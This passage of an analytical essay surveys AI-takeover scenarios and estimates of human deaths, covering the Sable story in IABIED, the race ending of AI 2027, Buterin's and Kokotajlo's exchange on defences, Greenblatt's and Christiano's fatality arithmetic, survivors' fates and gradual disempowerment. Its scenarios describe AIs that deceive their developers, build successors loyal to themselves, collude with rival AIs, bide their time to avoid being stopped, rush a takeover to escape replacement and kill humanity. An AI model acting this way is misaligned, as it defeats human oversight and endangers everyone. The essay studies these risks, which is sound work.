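The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris raises that last question as his main complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a forum review whose title uses the book's initials. He liked the first two parts of the book, including the story. But he expects weaker AIs to have changed the world before anyone builds a superintelligence, and researchers to have had a lot of practice by then with systems that do harmful things nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this won't change the outcome, but he thinks they say almost nothing to justify that confidence.

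Collier, in *More Was Possible*, makes a similar objection to the sudden jump in ability on which she thinks the story relies. She says the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction and never properly defends it. Many researchers instead expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. The first 10 percent of deaths in the story don't depend on one, since Sable causes them more than two years before it becomes a superintelligence. Slower progress would give people more time to prevent the pandemic, but if they failed, it could also leave them living for longer under an AI that still needed them.

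Transformer's *Book Review* questions the story's ending. It accepts that a superintelligence might have goals very different from ours, but isn't convinced that the book shows why those goals must lead to our extermination. It points out that humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might suit us better. A commenter answered that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly because people want timber and farmland. This supports the claim that an indifferent power can do enormous harm without meaning to, but endangered monkeys are still alive, and some people might survive such a power too.

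Ball (2025) gave the harshest review, dismissing the story in *The end is nigh* as "third-rate sci-fi" and summarising the plot as an AI killing off humanity with a "mega-cancer". That summary leaves out the last stage, in which Sable no longer needs the people who have survived the disease.

### The video version

Many people will know the story from a 40-minute video by AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The channel explains its changes to the book's story in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most of which make Sable more like today's AI systems. In the book, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, thinks in strings of numbers and can spread a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. In the video, it thinks in words and runs as many separate copies. It also retrains itself directly, whereas in the book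 it has to influence the training that Galvanic carries out.

The channel wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to cause a disaster, without any major new invention. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of background reading for the video, lists sources on how realistic the story is, including some on AIs that resist being shut down or notice that they are being tested. This evidence is much more relevant to whether an AI might behave like Sable than to whether the resulting catastrophe would take three years.

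The makers say they also simplified parts of the plot to save time, such as the several waves of the book's pandemic. In the book, the later waves turn six months of emergency into years of decline, as the cancers return in people who thought they had been cured.

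## Dead within hours: the race ending of AI 2027

Sable keeps some people alive through a plague because it needs human workers. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, the AIs also depend on human labour at first, but they get the robots that replace it by making almost everyone rich. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with three other forecasters, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and describe the result as their best guess.

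The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against its makers, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "slowdown" ending they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans stay in control. In the "race" ending they vote 6–4 to carry on, and by the end of 2030 humanity is gone. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome.

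### Two and a half good years

After the vote, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The public knows nothing about this. Christmas 2027 is a time of great optimism, with a booming economy, friendlier politics and wonderful new apps. AI 2027 says this was probably the last month in which humans had any real chance of controlling their future, but nobody in the scenario notices the chance passing.

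In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to everyone. Workers lose their jobs, but governments advised by Agent-5 handle the change so well that the workers are happy to be replaced. New medicines arrive every week. Some of the unemployed move to special economic zones, where they earn huge salaries building factories while an AI instructs them through their phones and glasses. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month.

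The one long scare is an arms race. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries arm themselves with weapons including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. The rest of the world watches in horror. Then, in 2029, the AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The deal is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs that would rather not fight each other, but people take it as a triumph of diplomacy.

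By the end of 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and nearly everyone can live on a luxurious basic income. People understand that they are obsolete and that the AIs could easily overpower them. But nothing bad happens, and they grow more trusting each week. The few who are still frightened or unhappy can post angry messages, which change nothing, or enjoy the same extraordinarily good entertainment as everyone else.

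This good period lasts so long because the AI is cautious. In a footnote about Agent-5, the AI Futures Project explains that by waiting a few years the AI loses only a tiny share of what it could eventually gain in space, while moving too early might let humans stop it for good. Yudkowsky's hidden AI waits for the same reason. In his version people carry on with ordinary lives while it waits, whereas in AI 2027 they get the best years anyone has ever had.

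Nothing visibly changes until early 2030, when the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean. Consensus-1 then gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. AI 2027 says that this growth causes pollution and that people would once have resisted it, but the AI's hold over governments and the media now prevents that. It doesn't describe what living near the factories is like.

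### What happens in the attack, and what the authors leave out

AI 2027 describes the killing in two sentences. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that humans are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits while they silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people are dead "within hours". Drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people who had prepared bunkers.

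In AI 2027, the spray takes people by surprise while they still feel well, and kills most of them in less than a day. AI 2027 doesn't describe any symptoms, or say whether people stay conscious or whether the spray comes down everywhere at once. Its description would fit both someone who collapsed within a minute and someone who was ill for ten hours. Ten hours is long enough to look for your children, ring a hospital that can't help and find out that the same thing is happening everywhere. If the spraying took most of a day, people in the last cities would see the news from the first.

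AI 2027 gives the survivors even less attention. Most people die quickly, but the drones might find the survivors that afternoon or months later. A submarine crew could lose contact with the shore and wait for weeks without learning why, a very different experience from that of a family in a bunker who had watched the attack begin.

Robots also scan the victims' brains and store copies "for future study or revival". A footnote adds: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." That depends on whether a copy of your mind would be you, which philosophers dispute. A stored scan presumably feels nothing, and the scans are still in a memory bank when the story ends in 2035. But if an AI ever ran one, the upload might remember the attack and then find itself in a place the AI had chosen. This could be a rescue or something worse than death, depending on how the AI treated the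 upload, which is a question for the arguments about s-risk. The race ending therefore doesn't quite settle whether people's experience stops in 2030.

The choice of weapon deserves little weight. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but that working out the details is still useful, even when a particular detail is unlikely.

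### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a long criticism of AI 2027 in July 2025. He expects superhuman AI to take longer than the scenario predicts, but he set that aside to focus on the last step, where everyone dies. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied point by point.

Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI far better technology but doesn't improve people's defences. In it, people cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet a year later they have no better protection from germs than we have now. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in our buildings.

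He gives rough numbers. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If the three effects are independent, the new figure is

R = R0 / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R0 / 18.

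An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually range from 12 to 18, so these measures would just about stop it. But the weapons in the story are new and cause no symptoms while they spread. If the tests missed them, only the other two measures would help, and a reduction by a factor of 6 would leave something as contagious as measles still spreading quickly. Buterin therefore relies heavily on machines that continuously read the genetic material in the environment and flag sequences nobody has seen before. He thinks they would catch even weapons that become dangerous only in combination.

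He admits that this wouldn't stop killer drones the size of mosquitoes, or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, but he doubts that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory. He also says his defences would work only if local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control ran them, Consensus-1 couldn't hack all the defences at once, and it hadn't talked everyone out of wanting them. He thinks a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that an AI that expected its attack to fail even partly might decide not to try.

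Kokotajlo conceded part of this. His gut feeling is that the real events will be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and he could imagine "a messy war" instead of a single decisive strike. The authors had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short.

Kokotajlo didn't concede that humans would win. In the race ending, no friendly second-strongest AI is left by 2030 to install the filters, because the leading AIs have bought up, joined or crushed their competitors. The systems people would ask for protection are the ones planning to kill them, and those systems could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting any that would work. Tom Davidson, a commenter, thought people might notice, because OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their own list of the fifty best defences and be suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that a few employees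 might well conclude that the AI was evil but would never persuade enough of their colleagues.

He also distinguished between surviving the first strike and winning the war. France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers, but it would then have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. I find this the stronger half of his reply, since filters and sensors would not stop an army.

 

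### If the attack only partly worked

If Buterin is right about the first strike and Kokotajlo is right about the war, many more people would live through the first day. Cleaner air and stronger immune systems would protect some people completely, while others might get a smaller dose and be ill for weeks instead of hours. The survivors would know what had happened, and nearly all of them would be grieving. The system that attacked them would be the one that had been paying their income, making their medicines and running most of the economy, so it could do them great harm just by ceasing to supply them.

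If eight billion people all died over six hours, they would spend a combined total of about 5.5 million years living through the catastrophe. If half of them died that way and the other half held out for a year before losing, the total would be about four billion years, roughly 700 times as much. These durations are only illustrations, and a year of war isn't a year of constant agony. People would have time with their families, and most would probably rather have that year than not. Still, a defence that prevented a quick defeat but not a slow one could add enormously to the suffering.

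It could also last much longer than a year. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that an AI might not care if a few people stayed hidden underground for decades, since they could never build anything to threaten it.

The defences would look much better if they gave humans a real chance of winning or deterred the AI from attacking. Consensus-1 already waits until it is nearly certain of success, so making success less certain might just delay the attack and give people more good years first. Whether those years ended in safety would depend on whether the defenders or the AI used the time better. Buterin hopes that defenders would keep improving their protection, while Kokotajlo expects the AI to be quietly undermining it.

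### The authors' later forecasts

The title has caused some confusion about dates. In a note added in November 2025, the AI Futures Project said that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for AI with human-level general abilities, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. For a while, events seemed to lag behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

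In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that intervention.

Their actual forecasts have moved the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) responds to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, which would put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In the race ending, the attack comes almost three years after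 that point, so the attack would still fall in 2030 if the rest of the story kept to its timetable.

That condition is far from certain, and it depends on more than speed. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion that November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent, and Erdil put it at around 20 percent. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

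## How many would die in a takeover, and what would happen to survivors

Sable and Consensus-1 both end up killing everyone. Some people who take the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, including Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubt that a takeover would end that way. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he supposes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that about 50 percent of people now alive would then die "in expectation", meaning on average across the possible outcomes, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent.

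The 50 percent figure averages futures in which everyone dies with others in which hardly anyone does, so it doesn't mean Greenblatt expects half of humanity to die. It is the probability that a takeover, if it happened, would kill a randomly chosen person. Greenblatt doesn't address how long the deaths would take or what they would be like.

He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The editors of the forum LessWrong later featured their copy, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and he replied in a comment that he was sorry they had no better post on the subject to feature.

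### The arithmetic

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. AIs might kill people to win or keep power. Once in control, they might expand their industry until the Earth was uninhabitable, as Sable does when it boils the oceans. Or they might actually want people dead, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of humanity dies | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
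|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 8% | 4% | no figure |

Industrial expansion contributes most. Greenblatt thinks that all-powerful AIs with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of growth, so the question is whether they would have a reason. He puts the chance that they'd have at least a small one at 85 percent. He also sees a 20 percent chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or several AIs might be racing each other. An AI might also never get around to something it cared about so little, much as large organizations neglect cheap tasks that have nothing to do with their main work. The chance that people are spared is then

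0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70 percent. He adds a 30 percent chance that the AIs care about human survival a good deal more than this, and so lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the result to 72 percent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. After these adjustments, he is left with a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

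He is less sure about the takeover itself, which he thinks could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would be more dangerous at this stage, because they would be less confident of winning without killing their opponents. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people before one succeeded. But an AI might want human allies for a while.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or a little less if we allow for overlap, and Greenblatt rounds this to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he thinks about 35 percent of people die, so the total is

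0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

He doesn't show where the 35 percent comes from, but his other guesses lead to nearly the same number. They imply that in futures without extinction, industry kills about 17 percent of people on average, the takeover kills about 21 percent, and an AI that wanted people dead would add a few percent more. If these causes are independent, together they kill about 36 percent.

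The arithmetic is consistent, but every input is a guess. After some weeks of argument in the LessWrong comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25 percent to about 35 percent, and put "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25 percent. If the second estimate also covers only industrial expansion, his total chance of extinction would rise to roughly 32 percent. One reader told him that we may not know enough to put any number on this.

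### What he counts as death

Greenblatt's 50 percent includes some people who would still be alive. In a footnote, he counts people whom an AI changes without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as death or worse, or if it turns them into someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, and people changed this way might say they were happy.

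He counts uploading, in which an AI scans someone's brain and runs the copy, as death only if the person wouldn't accept it after thinking it over. They could object to the scanning or to what happened to them afterwards. Two people could therefore go through the same procedure and only one would count as dead.

The figure also excludes some terrible outcomes. According to another footnote, people might suffer fates as bad as death, or worse. Someone the AI imprisoned in misery for fifty years without altering their mind would apparently count as a survivor.

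Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. This would include a case where the AIs let everyone live to old age but prevented any more births. In guesses he made in 2023, he explicitly didn't count it as killing if an AI let people live a normal lifespan and then didn't let civilization continue. A 25 percent chance of extinction can therefore include outcomes where nobody is killed early, although the causes he discusses are mostly violent or environmental.

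### What it would cost to spare everyone

Greenblatt's 85 percent depends on an argument, begun two years earlier, about how much an AI would have to give up to spare people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that an indifferent AI wouldn't just ignore them. He said it could use the energy in living things. If it left them alone but surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People might also build another superintelligence that could rival it, so getting rid of them would be easier than guarding against them. Soares compared people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and which are still around because some people like them.

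The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but that the chance was closer to 50 percent than 99. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have by killing everyone. Sparing people would reduce its resources mainly by delaying its expansion into space. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that sets out later can reach slightly fewer galaxies. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month, which hardly matters if it plans to spend billions of years in space.

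He also calculated that for humanity as a whole, a trillionth would come to about $100 a year. We already spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers and honouring gods that many of us don't believe in. An AI wouldn't need to be very kind to spend the same share on us.

Christiano still gave even odds of billions of deaths because he thought AIs might have more urgent reasons to kill. If several AIs were at war with each other, a lead of a few days could decide the outcome, so they might seize the land and power that people depended on. A weak AI might make threats and carry them out, or it might kill because it had no other way to be sure that humans couldn't stop it. He considered indifference less likely to kill us than any of these. If he is right, many victims would live through something like an ordinary war, with shortages, warnings and time to be afraid, although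 he doesn't describe that experience.

Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for a long war over resources. He said his post was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all, and that he wasn't confident humanity would get nothing. It might get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", a place in an alien zoo, or even a star of its own. But it seemed to him that humanity could plausibly continue only by going through something he would call death.

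This led to an argument about what people are afraid of. Another commenter said that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so nobody should tell them they will almost certainly die unless it's true. Soares doubted that people would still feel that way after thinking about it. He said he had spent little time on the fate of survivors because he was mostly concerned with making the future of the universe wonderful.

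### Whether an AI would pay even that much

Yudkowsky disputes that an AI would spare people just because it would give up very little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth in a shell around the sun would reduce an AI's income by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't send someone that amount just because they asked.

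The arithmetic is right, but the comparison overlooks that Arnault would be refusing to give a stranger money, whereas the AI would be taking away light that people need to stay alive. Most of us wouldn't kill a stranger to gain $77. Greenblatt similarly says that even people who care mainly about the total amount of good in the universe probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But an AI might not have such scruples.

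A commenter on LessWrong objected to the idea that an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples; they just buy peaches. In the same way, the AI might compare the Earth with the galaxy it would lose by waiting, and choose the galaxy every time. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a tiny proportion of its resources however rich it became. Both kinds are possible, but his estimate depends on the proportional kind being common, and the commenter thought that kind was natural for humans but a bad fit for AIs trained by reward.

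In *Transcript*, a Q&A for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would spare us if it cared about us even a very tiny amount. But he thinks making it care that much is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to building a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11. Greenblatt thinks AIs are reasonably likely to have some respect for the wishes of existing beings, even if companies do no more alignment work than they need to sell their products.

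His argument that AIs might spare us relies even more on trade than on kindness. Aliens that an AI met later might reward it for keeping humans alive. The AI might also engage in "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other wants and act as if they had made a deal. He later estimated a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough on their own to devote one part in ten billion of their resources to us. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs care about such bargains and nobody offers more for something else.

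A sceptical reader on Redwood Research's site liked the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He gave about 1 percent each to kindness left over from training and to deals with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens, who would have to want these particular humans to survive and not accept a trillion other happy beings in their place. On training, he thought that if developers managed to make an AI care about people properly, it probably wouldn't take over.

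Putting the sceptic's upper figure into Greenblatt's formula gives 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, so humanity's chance of being spared by an expanding industry falls from 70 percent to 12 percent. Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends largely on one guess about minds that don't exist yet and aliens that may not exist. The sceptic's figure is no better supported. Greenblatt's argument shows that an AI would need few resources to keep humans alive, which makes near-certain extinction hard to defend, but it doesn't establish whether 25 percent is closer to the truth than 80 percent.

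### Could half of humanity die?

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin raises a different objection to Greenblatt's average, arguing that a takeover would probably kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He doesn't believe people would wait passively while the oceans warmed up. He thinks they would resist desperately, and either they would beat the AI while it was still weak or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

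Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect a city until the army loses. Levin compares this to plane crashes. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share such as 35 or 50 percent. He also doubts that a rogue AI would reason calmly about future galaxies, since today's systems often seem irrational or openly malicious when they defy people.

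He gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in "zoo-like conditions", an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These estimates cover all futures, including those with no takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

He doesn't explain the last step, but you get the same number by assuming that the first two groups are takeovers, that the middle group loses half its people on average, and that nobody takes over in the rest, which gives (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. The figure would be lower if some of the 63 percent were bloodless takeovers. If ten of those points were, for example, it would be about 70 percent. The figure therefore depends as much on whether AIs could seize power without killing many people as on what they would do afterwards.

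Greenblatt thinks people might survive a takeover, because human coups usually kill only a small part of the population and he expects that to carry over to AIs to some extent. His critics point out that a dictator needs people to rule and foreign countries to trade with, whereas an AI may need neither. Greenblatt replies that in AI 2027 the killing makes almost no difference to the AI's chances, because it has already built up its power quietly, and that earlier mass killing would only have provoked a stronger response. A commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI society could have several superintelligent police for every human, so people could hate their situation without being able to threaten anyone.

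Another commenter suggested that an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war to make a takeover easier. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly, and that total deaths would be less than a quarter of humanity. If he's right, the great majority would survive, but in a ruined world with an AI in charge. His estimates cover only deaths, not the hunger, radiation and grief that survivors would face.

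*Quick polls on AGI doom* (December 2025) suggests that an AI model might rush to take over because companies usually replace models after about a year, and that rushing would make it more likely to use or threaten violence. It adds that a model that had escaped could wait and take over more peacefully. In its poll, the median guess at the chance of mass deaths if someone builds human-level AI was 15 percent, but only 12 people answered that question.

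### Christiano's numbers in 2023 and 2026

Christiano's separate guesses from 2023 fit what he told Soares. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 percent, which implies a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill most people. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, a collection of quotations on the dispute, includes another comment in which he puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 percent.

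By November 2026 Paul Christiano was much more worried about a takeover happening soon. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of one within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He thinks the three-year risk is something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. When Patel asked him for a number a few days later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

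The lecture was less precise about deaths. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano as saying it was "reasonably likely many people would die during that transition", or shortly afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination. In a subheading, Wells makes a stronger claim than either of these, that AI "will probably kill most of us".

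Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The most likely cause of death can still be fairly improbable, so he wasn't necessarily predicting that most of them would die from AI. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada and accounts for only about a quarter of deaths. If a takeover had a 50 percent chance of happening and killed half of humanity on average, as Christiano guessed in 2023, each person's risk would also be about a quarter. He hasn't said that he still believes the 2023 figure, so this calculation shows only that his statement could be true without near-certain death from AI.

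### The lives of the survivors

In the least disruptive outcome in Greenblatt's notes, the AIs leave the Earth intact and do most of their building in space. He thinks this would delay them by less than three years, and probably less than one. People might keep their homes, families and climate while losing all control over the future. He doesn't discuss whether they would have jobs, modern medicine or elections that decided anything important. The poll on doom lists two versions of such a world. In one, the AI watches everybody to stop them from building a rival or leaving for space. In the other, it prevents both with little intrusion. Human welfare rises rapidly in both versions, but constant surveillance could make the first feel very different to live in.

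Shelters would take fewer resources. The AIs could let their industry grow until they could build enough shelters, pause while they collected everyone, and then destroy the environment outside. Greenblatt guesses that collecting people would take less than a year and probably less than a month. To move eight billion people in a month, the machines would have to pick up about 270 million a day, or 22 million a day if they took a year. Families would have very little time to decide whether this was a rescue, and probably no way to refuse. Greenblatt's notes include neither these daily figures nor the families' situation, and treat the evacuation as a small delay for the AI.

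He doesn't say what the shelters would be like inside either. A commenter refers to "minimally-satisfying-shelters", and Greenblatt says the AIs could improve them as they grew richer. After a few decades they could give humanity a star while giving up almost nothing. A child might then grow up underground and move somewhere far better as an adult, but the argument shows only that the AIs would have the resources for this.

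In one scenario in the poll, an AI keeps about a thousand people in a bunker until the overheated Earth recovers and their descendants can repopulate it. Humanity would escape extinction, but only about one person in eight million would survive. In another, the AI freezes everyone and thaws them when the planet is habitable again. If this worked, people might experience the catastrophe as falling asleep and waking up in a changed world. One participant thought such outcomes too unstable to take seriously, arguing that powerful groups don't keep people who are useless to them and in the way.

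Uploading would use the least of the AIs' resources, perhaps a trillionth. The copies might live better than people in shelters, but only if an AI ran them. It could instead store them indefinitely in case a buyer turned up, and Greenblatt agrees that someone whose copy never runs again is dead. He expects that an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, because it would take so few resources. The sceptic on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI filling its computers with crude imitations of humans who praise its work all day, in which case no living person would have survived.

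Consent to being uploaded would be hard to judge. An AI could destroy the Earth and then offer people a choice between death, a basic shelter and a much more comfortable life as an upload. The commenter who suggested this thought most people would choose the upload, but called that ambiguous consent at best. Another pointed out that many religious people would find uploading more frightening than death, particularly if the AI might trade them to aliens who would keep them in a zoo.

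How well the survivors lived would probably depend on why the AI had kept them. If it respected their wishes, it might leave them to run their own towns and schools. If it was saving them for a buyer, it would care about what the buyer wanted, which might be an unchanged copy of each person in storage. An AI that kept people as hostages could threaten to make them suffer, a danger that falls under s-risks. In Greenblatt's estimate, a person in a pleasant town and a hostage would both count as alive, as long as the AI hadn't altered their minds.

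## Gradual disempowerment: losing the means to live over years or decades

Greenblatt's estimates assume that AIs have already seized power, but people could also be disempowered gradually, without a seizure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five co-authors, gives the best-known account of how this could happen. They think it could end in extinction even if no group of AIs ever plotted against us, but they give no timetable of their own.

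### Why institutions need people

The argument begins with the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, which is a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and that we overlook it because every society so far has depended on people.

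Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and wages have made up about 60 percent of output for more than a century. You can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work, and you have money to spend because you work too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. An AI that did nearly all mental work better would leave few jobs to move to. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and so fall behind even before AI could do those jobs.

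Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI police would not need its citizens for any of this. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a state to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist and one of the co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He pointed out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

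Culture is the least obvious case. Until now, beliefs and customs have needed people to spread them, so those that ruined everyone who adopted them tended to die out. If AIs wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful belief could spread even if it ruined the people who held it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, connects this risk to individual conversations. Deferring to an AI can leave someone with false beliefs or with values that aren't really their own, though deferring isn't harmful in itself. If teams of people and AIs with this problem outcompete purely human teams, a growing share of important work may serve values that people don't hold.

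A loss in one area worsens losses in other areas. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to pass laws protecting workers. Some remedies move the problem to another area. A basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

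### What the paper claims about people's lives

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but can still live well, and absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. They describe both for each part of society.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages shrink towards nothing, but people may live well on investments, benefits or a basic income | Land, energy and raw materials become too expensive, and some necessities are no longer for sale |
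| Culture | Art and entertainment flourish, and AIs serve as friends, partners and therapists | AIs manipulate people in ways that override their judgment, or use them in ideological battles they barely understand |
| State | Crime and corruption fall and services improve, but elections decide little | People live under laws they can't follow and a state that treats them as a nuisance or a threat |

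Relative disempowerment could be very comfortable. "Gradual Disempowerment" accepts that quality of life might never fall below today's level, and objects mainly to humanity losing the power to choose its future. Under absolute disempowerment, the paper predicts hardship, but not a shortage of everything. AI would make thinking cheap, so people who couldn't afford housing might still have absorbing virtual worlds and drugs that kept them in a pleasant state of mind. The paper also compares people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is odd in a passage about people who can't afford necessities, because the cattle are given food and shelter.

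The paper covers the route to extinction in a few sentences. It argues that people would lose influence worldwide and permanently, and that keeping them alive uses a substantial share of the world's resources. If they could no longer command those resources, they might be unable to feed or protect themselves, so the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Past societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they couldn't run without people, but a society run by AI might keep going.

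Kulveit and his co-authors don't say what a "similar outcome" would be, how the last people would die or how long it would take. They do quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance, in addition to the risk from other AI dangers, that humanity would gradually hand over control and then die out from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. If he is right, "gradual" could mean ten or twenty years, and most people alive today would experience the whole process.

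### One household over about thirty years

Suppose a payroll clerk and a paralegal rent a house together and earn $60,000 a year between them. They spend $20,000 on rent, food and energy and $40,000 on everything else. These figures are invented, but the order of events follows the paper and Duvenaud's interview.

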